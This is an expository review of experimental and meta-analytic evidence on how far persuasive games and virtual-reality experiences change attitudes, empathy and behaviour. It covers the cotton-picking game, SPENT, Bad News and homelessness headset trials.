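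It is unclear whether a rule-based argument works through careful thought, as when a player works out why a city keeps losing money, or through patterns that people pick up without noticing. *The Psychological Reality of Procedural Rhetoric* (Anderson, Karzmark and Wardrip-Fruin, 2019) describes an experiment by Day and Goldstone in which people used a fan to control a ball attached to two elastic bands. Some had to keep the ball still, while others had to make it swing as far as possible. They then managed a city's population by timing advertisements, in a text-only task that secretly followed the same mathematics. People learned the second task faster when its goal matched the first, whether or not they saw the connection. The experiment shows that people can carry over a skill without noticing, but not that they can pick up a belief about cities that way.

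### The cotton-picking experiment

In My Cotton Picking Life, a short game from 2012, the player is a child forced to pick cotton by hand in Uzbekistan. Picking means clicking over and over, which is deliberately dull. When players give up, they learn how little money the cotton they picked would have earned.

In *Procedural arguments of persuasive games* (2020), Jacobs, Werning and colleagues used this game to test whether rules persuade and by which route. They divided 241 participants among four versions. Picking cotton was as slow as in the original in the two "strong" versions, while in the two "weak" ones each click gathered so much that players met the daily quota in seconds. The story and visual style stayed the same.

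The researchers also tried to vary mental load, the amount a person has to keep track of at once. One strong version and one weak version had only a radio playing a local song. The other two had louder, distorted music, animated buttons, flocks of birds and visual noise across the screen.

The design can separate the two routes because load should interfere with careful thought. Let S and W be the average attitude change in the strong and weak versions. The key quantity is how much the advantage of the strong rules shrinks under load:

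(S − W) at low load − (S − W) at high load

Suppose strong rules moved attitudes by 6 points and weak rules by 3 when cognitive load was low, but strong rules moved them by only 4 points and weak rules still by 3 when load was high. The advantage of strong rules would shrink by 2 points, from 3 to 1, which would be a sign that players needed to think carefully to get the argument. A change near zero would suggest that they absorbed it with little effort.

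In *The experience of procedurality* (2019), Jacobs reports that the weak rules halved the change in players' views about the intensity of cotton picking, which was the main measure. But the attempt to vary mental load failed. Players of the busier versions did not report a higher load, and their attitudes hardly differed from those of other players. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether players process rules carefully or by shortcut, because there was probably no extra load to interfere with careful thought.

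The halving is still good evidence for Bogost's central claim. Players saw the same fields and followed the same story, so the difference must come from how the picking worked. But weakening the rules left half of the change in place. That half must come from the story, the pictures or the remaining clicks, unless people changed their answers simply because the researchers asked them about cotton twice.

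The result is also limited because the attitude that changed concerned how hard the work is, which tedious clicking imitates directly. Players may have reasoned their way to a conclusion, or they may just have been bored and judged the job by their boredom. Neither explanation would show that players of the tax game from the previous section would come to believe its hidden claim about taxpayers, which they can't physically feel as they play.

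An earlier trial points the same way. *Play to Win Over* compared the original cotton game with a YouTube clip on the same subject among 237 people. The two conveyed messages about slavery and what people can do about it equally well, or nearly so, but the game better conveyed how severe and endless the labour is.

Rules don't seem to have a general advantage over stories. *Playing against abuse* (Jacobs, Jansz and Kneer, 2019) tested two games about violence in teenage relationships on 262 people. One, *Another Chance*, relies on the story of a girl who realises that her boyfriend is abusive, while the other, *Power and Control*, relies on its rules. Both changed some attitudes compared with an unrelated game, and the study did not detect a difference between their effects. But *Another Chance* took about three times as long to play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

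### When players have to find the argument

The cotton game includes an explanation of what the clicking stands for. To study what happens with less explanation, Anderson and colleagues had 43 students play September 12th, LIM and Threes JS, a number puzzle with no message. In LIM, the player steers a multicoloured block through a maze of hostile blocks. Holding down a key lets the block blend in, but the block then slows and eventually stops, and the player sees less of the maze. Critics have interpreted the game as depicting the strain of hiding who you are, particularly for queer people.

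After September 12th, 90% of students who answered said the game was making an argument, and their descriptions of it matched Frasca's intentions. After LIM, 60% said the game was making an argument, but 44% of the descriptions of that argument mentioned the need to fit in or the benefits of doing so, and only 16% mentioned encouragement to be oneself. Blending in does get the block past its enemies, so many students had learned the rule correctly but had drawn almost the opposite lesson from the one intended.

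Attitudes followed the same pattern. Students became less willing to excuse harm done in fighting terrorism after September 12th, with average scores falling from 2.90 to 2.41, or nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Their average opposition to conformity was 3.69 both before and after LIM. Students also rated September 12th as the most biased of the three games, so recognising an attempt to persuade evidently doesn't guarantee resistance. Anderson and colleagues caution that students who recognised the game's message may instead have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

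The board game in the Engelbrecht trial was a stricter test. In each round, players chose how much to prioritise social life, health and education. In the version with a procedural argument, prioritising social life "frequently" added six points to social life and took four from health. In the same way, prioritising health took points from education, and prioritising education took points from social life. In the final two rounds, players could choose only how often to socialise, which was meant to convey the helplessness of addiction. In the comparison version, choices had no side effects and players never lost control.

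The rules made no detectable difference to how strongly players intended to limit their drinking. The averages were 4.66 and 4.62 on a seven-point scale (d ≈ 0.03). With 149 players, the 95% interval for d runs from roughly −0.29 to 0.35, so a small effect remains possible. More tellingly, players of the two versions were about equally likely to perceive an argument and found the game about equally true to life. That is less surprising given that drinking appeared only in the text and none of the choices was about it, so a player could master the rules and learn only that looking after your health is bad for your grades.

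Players who perceived more of an argument intended to drink less, whichever version they played. This fits the idea that people have to identify an argument before it can persuade them, but people who already wanted to cut down may have been more likely to see one.

### How play can get in the way

A player who is still learning the controls may miss the game's argument. But the elaboration likelihood model implies that a busy player will also be worse at spotting a bad argument, so mental load should make strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. Engelbrecht and colleagues dropped an early design in which every choice affected all three areas of life because test players found it too complex. Even the simplified rules made the game harder, with a score of 2.36 on a four-point scale of challenge, compared with 1.71 without them.

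Play can also break the absorption that makes stories persuasive. In the same trial, players alternated between reading a passage and solving a puzzle, and those who read the story were no more absorbed than those who read the facts. The researchers suspect the puzzles interrupted the story. A choice between repairing the car and paying the rent may be less disruptive than moving a slider, because the choice is the next event in the story.

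Fun may be another distraction. Jacobs found that players who enjoyed the cotton game more changed their attitudes less, while those who found the experience meaningful changed more. Jacobs did not experimentally vary how much fun people had, though, so players who cared less about forced labour may have found the game easier to enjoy.

Players may also dismiss what happens because it is only a game. Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to its influence, but players have a further reason to doubt a game. They can reasonably suspect that a designer made the rent high just to keep the game challenging.

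The most awkward problem may be that choice, the feature that is supposed to make games persuasive, also gives players a sense of control. Roussos and Dovidio's players felt more control over events in SPENT than watchers did, which conflicts with the message that poverty is often beyond people's control. In the Engelbrecht trial, rules meant to convey helplessness instead made players feel more influence over the story (3.94 against 3.37 on a seven-point scale), and players who felt more influence felt slightly less at risk of addiction (r = −.17).

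Engelbrecht and colleagues suggest that designers should sometimes take control away from the player. The cotton game and September 12th, which did shift attitudes, both make the player's efforts futile. Two games are too few to establish a rule, and giving players control may well help when the message is that people can do something. For instance, both games about abusive relationships affected players' confidence that they could prevent abuse.

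## How much do persuasive games change attitudes and behaviour?

Researchers have tested games about asthma, diet and vaccines far more often than games about poverty or war, so the best estimates of how well games work come from health education. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* (Huang et al., 2026) reviewed 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants in 19 countries. More than half of the trials recruited only children or adolescents. The review's definition of "attitudes" included beliefs, perceptions and intentions, so an asthmatic child's confidence in managing the illness could count.

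They were able to pool 27 results on knowledge and 16 on attitudes:

| Outcome | Average SMD (95% interval) | Prediction interval | One session | Several sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.66 (0.32 to 0.99) | −0.97 to 2.29 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Attitudes | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.76) | −0.42 to 1.43 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

An SMD of 0.50 means that the average player had more favourable attitudes than about 69% of the comparison group. But the results varied widely, with an I² of 80.7% for attitudes and 89.1% for knowledge. The prediction interval for attitudes extends below zero, and if the true effects follow a bell curve, about one new game in eight would fail to improve attitudes or would make them worse.

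Huang and colleagues describe these results as gains over traditional education, but nine of the 16 attitude trials compared the game with no intervention, and two compared it with usual care. Only five gave the comparison group another lesson, such as a class or a website. In one of these, 374 adults in Singapore either played a vaccination game or used educational web pages. Attitudes improved in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. The figure of 0.50 therefore mostly reflects comparisons with no intervention, so a charity can't use it to choose between a game and a short film.

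Games that people played several times had larger effects than games they played once. These results come from different trials, so the games played several times may also have been better or covered easier topics. Still, for a browser game that most people play once, an effect of 0.30 is a better guide than 0.50.

The reviewers also checked each trial for bias, for example whether the researchers could have picked which results to report. Of the 35 trials that randomised individuals, they rated 11 as low risk and 24 as raising some concerns, mainly because the researchers had not registered a plan in advance or had reported some outcomes incompletely. They rated none as high risk overall, although they found a high risk in one area for two trials, which would normally make the whole trial high risk under the Cochrane tool they used. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for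 knowledge and low to moderate for attitudes. "Moderate" usually means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate, and "low" means that it may be substantially different.

Small trials with disappointing results may also go unpublished. Egger's test checks for a sign of this, whether smaller trials report larger effects. Huang and colleagues said in their methods that they would treat a p-value below .10 as a warning. They got .006 for knowledge and .05 for attitudes but reported a potential problem only for knowledge, although by their own threshold both averages may be too high.

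They also ranked the formats using a network meta-analysis, which can compare formats that no trial has tested against each other. If web games beat lectures by five points and phone games beat lectures by three, the estimated advantage of web games over phone games is two points. Offline computer games, web games and virtual reality ranked highest for attitudes, at 11 to 13 points above traditional education. But the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a format, because a point doesn't mean the same thing in every trial. Average attitude scores at the start ranged from about 2 in one trial to 77 in another.

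### Why effects shrink on the way to behaviour

*A meta-analysis of serious digital games for healthy lifestyle promotion* (DeSmet et al., 2014) pooled 54 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.26 on behaviour and 0.08 on clinical outcomes. If the comparison group's scores follow a bell curve, the average player behaved more healthily than about 60% of that group but had better clinical outcomes than only about 53% of it.

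Effects can shrink like this even if every step works, because each outcome may only partly determine the next. If a game raises knowledge by 0.66 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of knowledge improves behaviour by 0.4, the game improves behaviour by 0.66 × 0.4, or about 0.26. If each standard deviation of behaviour then improves health by 0.3, the effect on health is about 0.08. The 0.4 and 0.3 are invented to fit the pooled figures, and a game could also change behaviour without teaching anyone a fact.

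Knowledge is also the easiest outcome to change because researchers can test exactly what the game taught. A child may learn which foods are healthy and still eat whatever is on the table at home. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) points out that in standard models of health behaviour, knowledge alone is not enough to change what people do. People also need suitable attitudes and intentions, and self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry out the behaviour. The review covered 39 controlled studies of health messages in popular media, such as soap operas and theatre, and found the largest effects on knowledge and self-efficacy.

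A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that story-based health games improved players' knowledge, self-efficacy and behaviour. The results depended on the type of story and the age of the players.

Some games may have large effects on behaviour. *Re-Mission*, the cancer game that Khalil tested on students, led young patients to follow their treatment more closely, according to a review in *Measuring Effectiveness of Persuasive Games Using an Informative Control Condition* (Soekarjo and van Oostendorp, 2015). *Impact of Serious Games on Body Composition, Physical Activity, and Dietary Change* (2024) pooled ten studies with 914 participants and found that games increased children's physical activity by a standardised mean difference of 0.61. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.19, so the average effect could be negligible or very large. The programmes lasted four to 28 weeks, so they are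 a poor guide to the effects of a game played for 15 minutes.

Behaviour can also revert when the game stops. Soekarjo and van Oostendorp report that people who played *Power Agent*, a game about saving energy, used less energy during the game, but their use rose again right after it.

### Helping refugees

In *Darfur is Dying*, the player has to leave a refugee camp in Sudan without being caught by the militia, and most attempts fail. In *Effects of a Serious Game on Role-Taking and Willingness to Help* (2010), Peng, Lee and Heeter compared the game with a text that gave the same information. Players reported more willingness to help people in Darfur than readers did. In a second experiment, players also reported more willingness to help than people who only watched the game.

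Willingness meant how likely people thought they were to donate, discuss the crisis or forward the message, so it measured intentions rather than actual behaviour. Steinemann, Iten and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change*, describe an earlier experiment by three of them that used real money. Each participant played *Darfur is Dying*, made choices in an interactive text, read an ordinary text or watched a video, all telling the same story. They could then give part of their payment to a charity for refugees. People in the two interactive groups gave more than people in the other two, and the interactive text worked as well as the animated game.

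The later study tested interactivity more strictly, using a story about a single parent who loses her home. Some of its 634 participants made eight decisions during the story, such as whether to open a letter at once or wait until the evening. The researchers then gave each resulting version to someone else to read without choices. This "yoked" design meant that both groups saw the same mix of events and differed only in whether they made the choices.

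Both groups gave about 30% of a one-dollar reward to a housing charity. The estimated effect of choosing was an increase of one percentage point, with a standard error of three, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to 7 points. Choosing made people feel more responsible for what happened to the character, but this feeling was not reliably linked to donations.

Steinemann and colleagues offer two explanations for why this result differs from their earlier one. One is that the choices in the new study were too trivial. If the letter was opened late, the family lost a day of packing, and every version ended with a friend offering them a home, whereas one mistake in *Darfur is Dying* can end the game. The other is that the earlier studies were too small. A small study can produce a statistically significant result only if its estimate happens to be large, so the significant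 results that are published tend to exaggerate the effect. The new study had more participants and a plan registered in advance, so it is the stronger evidence on simple choices in a text. It doesn't show whether choices with serious consequences would have a larger effect.

*Against All Odds*, another refugee game, does have such choices. The player flees an unnamed country after a military coup and has to decide, for example, whether to leave an injured friend at the border. Staying leads to prison or death. In *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game*, van ’t Riet, Meeuwes and colleagues (2018) tested the game in three experiments.

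In the first experiment, 131 students played the game, watched part of a television programme about refugees, read a newspaper interview with two refugees, or did none of these. Average willingness to help was 5.13 on a seven-point scale after the game, 5.35 after the programme, 5.19 after the interview and 4.94 with no treatment. The second experiment replaced the interview with a written account of the game's events. Average willingness was 5.28 after the game, 5.42 after the text and 5.53 with no treatment. The game took about 15 minutes and the text about two and a half.

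Both experiments were small, so their combined result is more informative than either alone. Compared with no treatment, the game's effect was d = 0.20 in the first experiment and −0.33 in the second. The weighted average is −0.07, with a 95% interval from about −0.42 to 0.28. This interval excludes an effect as large as the 0.50 average for health games, at least among these students. However, they had little room to improve, since the untreated students already scored around 5 out of 7.

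In the third experiment, 161 secondary school pupils either played the game or watched an edited recording of it. Players felt more strongly than viewers that they were inside the character, but they were not substantially more willing to help. Participants in the first two experiments were also more eager to finish the text than the game, contrary to the researchers' assumption that interaction would hold people's attention better.

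### One energy game and two comparisons

Knol and De Vries tested *EnerCities*, a city-building game about sustainable energy, with 653 school students in five European countries. Students who had played it were more aware of energy issues and had more favourable attitudes to saving energy at home than those who had not. The researchers measured attitudes only afterwards, so they could not tell how much each student's attitudes had changed.

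Soekarjo and van Oostendorp then compared the game with 37 slides that used its screenshots and much of the same information. They randomly assigned 46 university students to spend about 20 minutes on one or the other. Attitudes to saving energy at home rose by 0.07 points on a seven-point scale after the game and 0.17 after the slides. Support for measures such as carbon taxes and solar subsidies rose by 0.18 after the game and 0.04 after the slides. None of these changes was statistically reliable.

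Knowledge rose in both groups, by 2.74 points out of 15 for players and 4.02 for readers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Readers also found the information more credible than players did (5.74 against 4.83 on a seven-point scale). Putting facts in a game may therefore make them less credible, perhaps because people expect games to contain made-up things.

The trial was too small to prove that the game and the slides were equally good. With 23 people in each group, it was likely to detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. But the slides were a fairer comparison than most studies of persuasive games use. Soekarjo and van Oostendorp searched for persuasive games in 2014 and found 60, only 15 of which had been tested empirically. Eight of those tests had a control group, and only one gave that group information similar to the game's.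 In that test, a game about homelessness made players more sympathetic than a similar story made readers, but neither group's attitudes changed significantly.

### Did SPENT make players blame the poor?

Roussos and Dovidio suspected that SPENT could do the opposite of what its makers want, because making choices for a poor character would lead players to think that poor people control their own fate. In their first trial, this did not happen. Players' average belief that poverty is controllable was 3.03 on a six-point scale, slightly below the 3.18 of people who had played the disaster game. Players who lasted the whole month, and so had the most reason to feel in control, tended to support government help more than those who ran out of money.

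The evidence for a backfire comes from their second study, in which 47 students at an Ivy League university played either SPENT or *Garbage Dreams*, a game about recycling in Cairo. At least a week earlier, the students had answered questions about meritocracy, the idea that people get ahead through effort and ability. The two groups did not differ overall in warmth towards the poor. But among students with weak meritocratic beliefs, SPENT players blamed poor people more, by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, and felt less warmth towards them, by 1.48 points on an 11-point scale. Students with strong meritocratic beliefs showed no reliable effect.

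If this is right, SPENT put off the players who were already most sympathetic. But the estimate depends on how effects differed among only 47 people, and the questions about meritocracy did not measure a single belief very consistently. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues also did not find that SPENT increased blame in their larger trial. The result is a reason to test a game on different kinds of players, but it is weak evidence that SPENT usually backfires.

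Personal experience may also affect how much a game changes attitudes. In the first trial, SPENT made participants below the poverty line warmer towards the poor by about 7 points on the 50-point scale, but hardly affected the others. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). If the difference is real, the game mostly changed the attitudes of people who already knew what it was meant to teach, which is a problem for a charity that hopes to reach the better off.

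Hernández-Ramos and colleagues asked 55 SPENT players what they had learned. Twenty-two mentioned structural causes of poverty, but only two mentioned a structural solution, such as government aid or a higher minimum wage. These answers fit the researchers' explanation for the shortage of petition signatures, which is that SPENT draws attention away from political remedies.

Hernández-Ramos and colleagues cite two trials of SPENT with more encouraging results. In one, attitudes towards poor people improved, especially among players who had thought worst of them. In the other, pharmacy students' empathy was still higher nine months later. Trials of the same game have therefore found gains, no detectable change and, in one small subgroup, harm, so one successful trial doesn't prove that a game works.

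### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

Some games are designed to make people harder to persuade. In *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The player learns techniques such as impersonating experts, stirring up anger and inventing conspiracies. This approach is called inoculation, because a weak dose of manipulation is supposed to help people resist stronger doses later.

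Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, studied about 15,000 people who played *Bad News* online. Players rated misleading posts as less reliable after the game than before it. The study had no control group, but later experiments that compared *Bad News* with an unrelated game also found lower ratings for fake news.

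Lower ratings for fake news may mean that players have become better at telling it from true news. They may also mean that players now distrust everything. Signal detection theory, a method for separating ability from caution, measures the ability to tell the two apart like this:

d′ = z(share of true news believed) − z(share of fake news believed)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. The measure d′ is different from the effect size d.

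Suppose people believe 70% of true headlines and 30% of fake ones before playing, which gives a d′ of about 1.05. After playing, they believe 50% of the true headlines and 15% of the fake ones. They now believe half as many fake headlines, but their d′ is still about 1.05, so they are no better at telling fake from true.

This matters because most people see far more true news than fake. In a feed with 95 true stories and five fake ones, the players in this example would reject 19 more true stories and less than one more fake story.

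In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. They argued that, when the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not help players tell true news from fake but made them more likely to call any item false.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon et al., 2025) has since applied the same kind of analysis to pooled inoculation experiments, with more favourable results. Inoculation made people better at telling true items from fake ones without making them more suspicious in general. Its authors support inoculation, and one of them, van der Linden, helped to develop *Bad News*. Both results can be right, because inoculation also comes in other formats,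 such as videos, and the average across formats can be positive even if some games only make people wary. Tests of such games should include as many true items as fake ones, make them equally plausible, and report belief in both.

### From health lessons to politics

Health games have an advantage over political games because most of their players already share the designer's goal. A teenager with asthma wants fewer attacks, so the designer only has to explain how to prevent them. A player who opposes immigration may want the opposite of what a refugee game promotes, and has probably heard arguments against it.

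Persuasive health games may have smaller effects on controversial topics. Huang and colleagues found the largest effects for games about cancer and chronic disease, and smaller ones for vaccination, which is among the more politically disputed topics in their review. The trials on these topics also differed in their players and measures, so controversy may not be the reason.

The single-session average of 0.30 is a sensible first estimate for a political game that people play once, though trials on contested subjects mostly found lower effects. In the Roussos and Dovidio trial, playing SPENT had an effect of about 0.18 on warmth towards the poor, and *Against All Odds* had an average effect of −0.07 on willingness to help. September 12th had a better result, but its study had no separate group that never played the game. Roussos and Dovidio also cite research in which Israeli Jews and Palestinians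 felt more positively about each other after playing a game about their conflict. Games can therefore shift views even on bitter disputes, but there are too few good trials to say how often. All of these games were made by hand, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI-generated games.

Trials may overstate how useful these games are, because participants have agreed to take part and researchers tell them to finish. Van ’t Riet and colleagues asked players who failed a level of *Against All Odds* to keep trying until they had completed four levels. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike a game's politics can close it or never open it. If a game moves those who finish it by 0.30 standard deviations, but only one in ten of the intended audience finishes and the rest are unaffected, the average effect on that audience is 0.03 standard deviations.

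Participants may also give the answers they think researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes playing a struggling single parent can easily guess why the next question is about poor people. A control group that plays an unrelated game gets no such clue, so a difference between the groups may come from participants trying to please the researchers. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving both groups the same message in different formats, as with the energy slides, or by measuring what people do in private. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues did the latter by letting students choose their donations behind a screen.

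Most trials on contested subjects measure effects only within minutes of the game, but a campaign needs the effect to last until people vote. In one health trial covered by Huang's review, a sex education game produced gains in knowledge that lasted 12 months. But in the older review by Soekarjo and van Oostendorp, none of the four studies that tested players again later found a lasting gain in knowledge. Changes in political opinion are also harder to sustain because opponents keep making their case after the game ends.

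Publication bias could be worse in politics than in health. A university team can publish a null result, as Steinemann and colleagues did, and a registered plan makes it harder to hide one. A party or pressure group that tests its own game doesn't have to publish the results, and has good reason not to if the game fails. It may also withhold a success to avoid helping its rivals. We may therefore learn little from published trials about how well campaigns' privately tested games work.

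## Does virtual reality persuade more than a screen or a page?

Nearly all the games in the last section ran on an ordinary screen. A headset replaces the screen with a view that surrounds the user and shifts as they turn their head. In a 2015 TED talk, the film-maker Chris Milk called virtual reality the "ultimate empathy machine". According to Herrera and colleagues, organisations such as Facebook, the headset maker HTC and the United Nations later put millions of dollars into projects that use headsets to promote empathy and social welfare.

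Many studies show only that people feel differently after a headset scene than before it, or that one headset scene works better than another. A charity that already has a film or a leaflet can't use these studies to tell whether a headset would add anything.

### What the reviews compare

Canet and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, pooled 85 studies with 11,746 participants. The studies measured how people responded to vulnerable groups, such as refugees or people with schizophrenia, immediately after a headset experience. The average effect was g = 0.44 in the 66 older studies and 0.36 in the 19 newer ones. Only 41 of the 85 studies set out to compare the headset with a less immersive version of the same production, so the 0.44 average is not an estimate of what the headset adds. Another 20 compared different kinds of headset experience,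 and some measured the same people before and after one.

The review also breaks the results down by what the headset was up against:

| Headset compared with | Comparisons | Average effect (g) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat screen with a fixed view | 21 | 0.53 | Yes |
| A screen on which users can turn the view | 11 | 0.28 | No (p = .08) |
| A text | 6 | 0.45 | No (p = .43) |
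| Imagining or reading oneself into someone's place | 8 | 0.31 | No (p = .15) |

The headset has a clear advantage only over a flat screen with a fixed view. When screen users can look around too, the p-value of .08 implies a confidence interval for the headset's advantage from just below zero to about 0.6. Results varied so much across the comparisons with text (I² = 98%) that their average means little. When Canet and Marin-Garcia dropped three extreme results, the average fell to 0.30 but became statistically significant. This is a reasonable check, but they chose which results to drop after seeing them. They suggest that text may work well because readers imagine for themselves what the headset would show.

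The doctoral thesis *How good is "VR for Good"?* (Nikolaou, 2022) includes a meta-analysis, written with Annika Schwabe and Hajo Boomgaarden, that gives a smaller estimate. It reviews 50 findings from 39 studies on social attitudes, such as views about race or the environment. To isolate the headset's advantage, the researchers pooled 24 samples (1,878 people) in which every group received the same content. Attitudes were more favourable in the headset groups by g = 0.21 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.34), which puts the average headset user above about 58% of the comparison group. The effect varied between studies (τ² = 0.05), and about 95% of true effects would lie between −0.23 and 0.65, so some scenes may work worse in a headset than on a screen or a page.

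The averages of 0.53 and 0.21 can both be right. Canet and Marin-Garcia count empathy, intentions and behaviour as well as attitudes, while Nikolaou counts only attitudes. Nikolaou's average also combines screens and text, and it covers environmental topics, which Canet and Marin-Garcia leave out.

*Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) looked only at stories. Across 25 studies, more immersive equipment greatly increased people's feeling of being in the scene but increased empathy and persuasion only slightly. It did not reliably increase absorption in the story, though only four studies measured that.

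In the Canet and Marin-Garcia review, behaviour changed least. The average effect was 0.48 on empathy, 0.47 on intentions, 0.38 on attitudes and 0.14 on behaviour, which usually meant giving money. Only nine studies measured behaviour, and the differences between these averages could be due to chance. Still, health games also change what people say more than what they do.

The quality of the equipment may matter too. Studies that used a phone in a cheap viewer, often made of cardboard, had an average effect of 0.15, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.44 for proper headsets. A campaign that mails cardboard viewers to its supporters can't assume it will match the results of a laboratory trial.

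### Feeling for people and understanding them

Empathy can be emotional or cognitive. Emotional empathy is feeling something in reaction to another person's experience, such as distress at a child's hunger. Cognitive empathy is understanding what the other person thinks and feels. Martingano, Herrera and Konrath (2021), in *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*, found that headsets and similar systems improved only the emotional kind. They suggest that an evocative scene arouses feelings automatically, while understanding takes effort, such as imagining someone's life. A headset supplies the pictures, which removes the need for some of that effort.

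The distinction matters for campaigns about distant people. The NonProfit Times' *Virtual Reality Empathy Doesn’t Have Staying Power* explains that cognitive empathy sustains compassion for people we can't see or meet. A viewer who cries in the headset but understands refugees no better may feel little compassion for them a month later.

Reviews have reached different conclusions about virtual reality and empathy. Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues (2020) found an improvement in perspective-taking, which is close to cognitive empathy (d = 0.51, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.88), but no reliable improvement in empathy itself (d = 0.21, −0.37 to 0.79). Another version of their abstract gives 0.44 for empathy, with an interval that excludes zero. The review included only nine samples, so its averages could easily change.

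Canet and Marin-Garcia attribute part of the dispute to how studies measured empathy. Only three of the studies that Ventura and colleagues pooled measured cognitive empathy. A later review by Lee and others also found gains in cognitive empathy, but it relied heavily on a questionnaire for health workers that measures compassion as well as understanding. In Canet and Marin-Garcia's analysis, the average effects are 0.45 for emotional empathy and 0.20 for cognitive empathy. The cognitive effect is not statistically significant, but neither is the difference between the two effects, and only 12 studies measured cognitive empathy. It is plausible that headsets change feelings but not understanding, but the evidence is limited.

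### Films and scenes that respond

Many results about "virtual reality" concern 360-degree films, in which the viewer can look in any direction but can't walk around, pick anything up or change what happens. A computer-generated scene can allow all of these. Of the 87 productions that Canet and Marin-Garcia covered, 45 were 360-degree films and 39 were computer-generated.

Milk co-directed a 360-degree film, *Clouds Over Sidra*. Studies about refugee children use it and *The Displaced*, from the New York Times, far more often than any others. Much of the evidence that virtual reality is an "empathy machine" therefore comes from watching rather than acting, and it does little to test Bogost's idea that rules and consequences can persuade people.

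Films do at least as well as scenes in which people take part. The average effect was 0.53 for films in which viewers watch someone else's life and 0.40 for computer-generated scenes in which they live it in the first person, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much wider for intentions, 0.72 for films and 0.01 for scenes, but these averages come from ten studies of films and six of scenes.

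Such comparisons can't show that watching works better than taking part, because the films and the scenes had different subjects. Across the review, productions about refugees had an average effect of 0.56. Those about addiction, homelessness and transgender people averaged 0.09, perhaps because viewers hold people in these groups responsible for their own difficulties. A film about a refugee child may have a larger effect than a scene about a drug user simply because people already pity the child.

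Trials that show the same film on different devices are more informative, and their results are mixed. Nikolaou reports that Ma showed 216 students a film about malaria in Tanzania, either in a headset or on a flat screen, and found no difference between the groups in attitudes or willingness to help. In a trial by Bujić and others, a film about Syrian refugees improved attitudes to human rights more than a text did, but the headset had no reliable advantage over ordinary video.

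In another experiment, 55 Israeli students watched a Palestinian couple's encounter with Israeli soldiers. Those who saw it in a headset judged the soldiers' actions less moral and less justified than those who saw it on a flat screen. The researchers found similar effects five months later. The study was small, but it concerned a bitter political dispute on which most people already have firm opinions.

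*The Limited Benefits of Using Virtual Reality 360-Videos to Promote Empathy* (Martingano, 2021) reports a preregistered trial in which a 360-degree film made people feel more for child refugees, but only temporarily. The film was no better than an audiobook at increasing cognitive empathy, and it didn't lead to larger donations, which are a harder test of persuasion.

Researchers have rarely tested what being able to act adds to a headset scene. Canet and Marin-Garcia found only two studies that compared an interactive headset scene with a version in which users could do nothing. In a better-known experiment by Ahn, Bailenson and Park, 47 students either cut down a virtual tree or read a description of it. When they later had to clean up some water, those who had cut down the tree used fewer paper napkins. But the two groups gave similar answers about how much their own actions affected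 the environment. The tree-cutters had both acted and worn a headset, so either could explain the difference in napkin use.

### Becoming homeless in a headset

The second experiment by Herrera and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of the headset from the effect of the activity. They randomly assigned 439 people, aged 15 to 88, to four groups. One group entered the headset scene about losing a home, and another read the same story and imagined living it. A third did the same tasks on a 39-inch television with a keyboard and mouse. The fourth read a packet of facts and charts about local homelessness, with no story. Everyone could then sign a petition supporting an affordable housing measure, after a reminder that it would raise their taxes.

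| Group | Empathy (1 to 7) | Support for the housing measure (1 to 5) | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.79 | 3.91 | 75% |
| Story | 5.31 | 3.75 | 63% |
| Screen | 5.21 | 3.89 | 66% |
| Headset | 5.16 | 4.18 | 85% |

Comparing the headset with the screen is fairest because both groups could make the same choices. Headset users were 19 percentage points more likely to sign than screen users, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 30 points. The screen version did little better than the written story. The headset also outperformed the story in the first experiment, so the extra signatures are unlikely to be due to chance.

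But the headset beat the packet of facts by only 10 points, with an interval from about zero to 21, and the researchers did not find the difference statistically significant. A few pages of statistics may therefore have worked nearly as well as 15 minutes in a headset. The trial had no group that received nothing, so we don't know how many people would have signed anyway.

Herrera and colleagues conclude that empathy probably didn't produce the signatures. The people who read the facts felt the least empathy but signed more often than those who read the story or used the screen. Headset users signed most often, yet reported no more empathy than the story and screen groups. The team suggests that people may have become more aware of the problem or wanted to look good, although the researcher left the room while they decided.

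The donations were uninformative because about 70% of participants gave the maximum of $10. In the first experiment, where fewer people gave the maximum, headset users donated $6.02 on average and readers $5.44, but the difference could be due to chance. The only evidence in these trials that the headset affected behaviour therefore comes from one petition.

The first experiment also followed people for eight weeks, which few such studies do. It measured attitudes to homeless people on a nine-point scale:

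| Time after the experience | Headset | Story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6.56 | 6.39 | 0.17 |
| 2 weeks | 6.54 | 5.98 | 0.56 |
| 4 weeks | 6.40 | 6.00 | 0.40 |
| 8 weeks | 6.35 | 6.07 | 0.28 |

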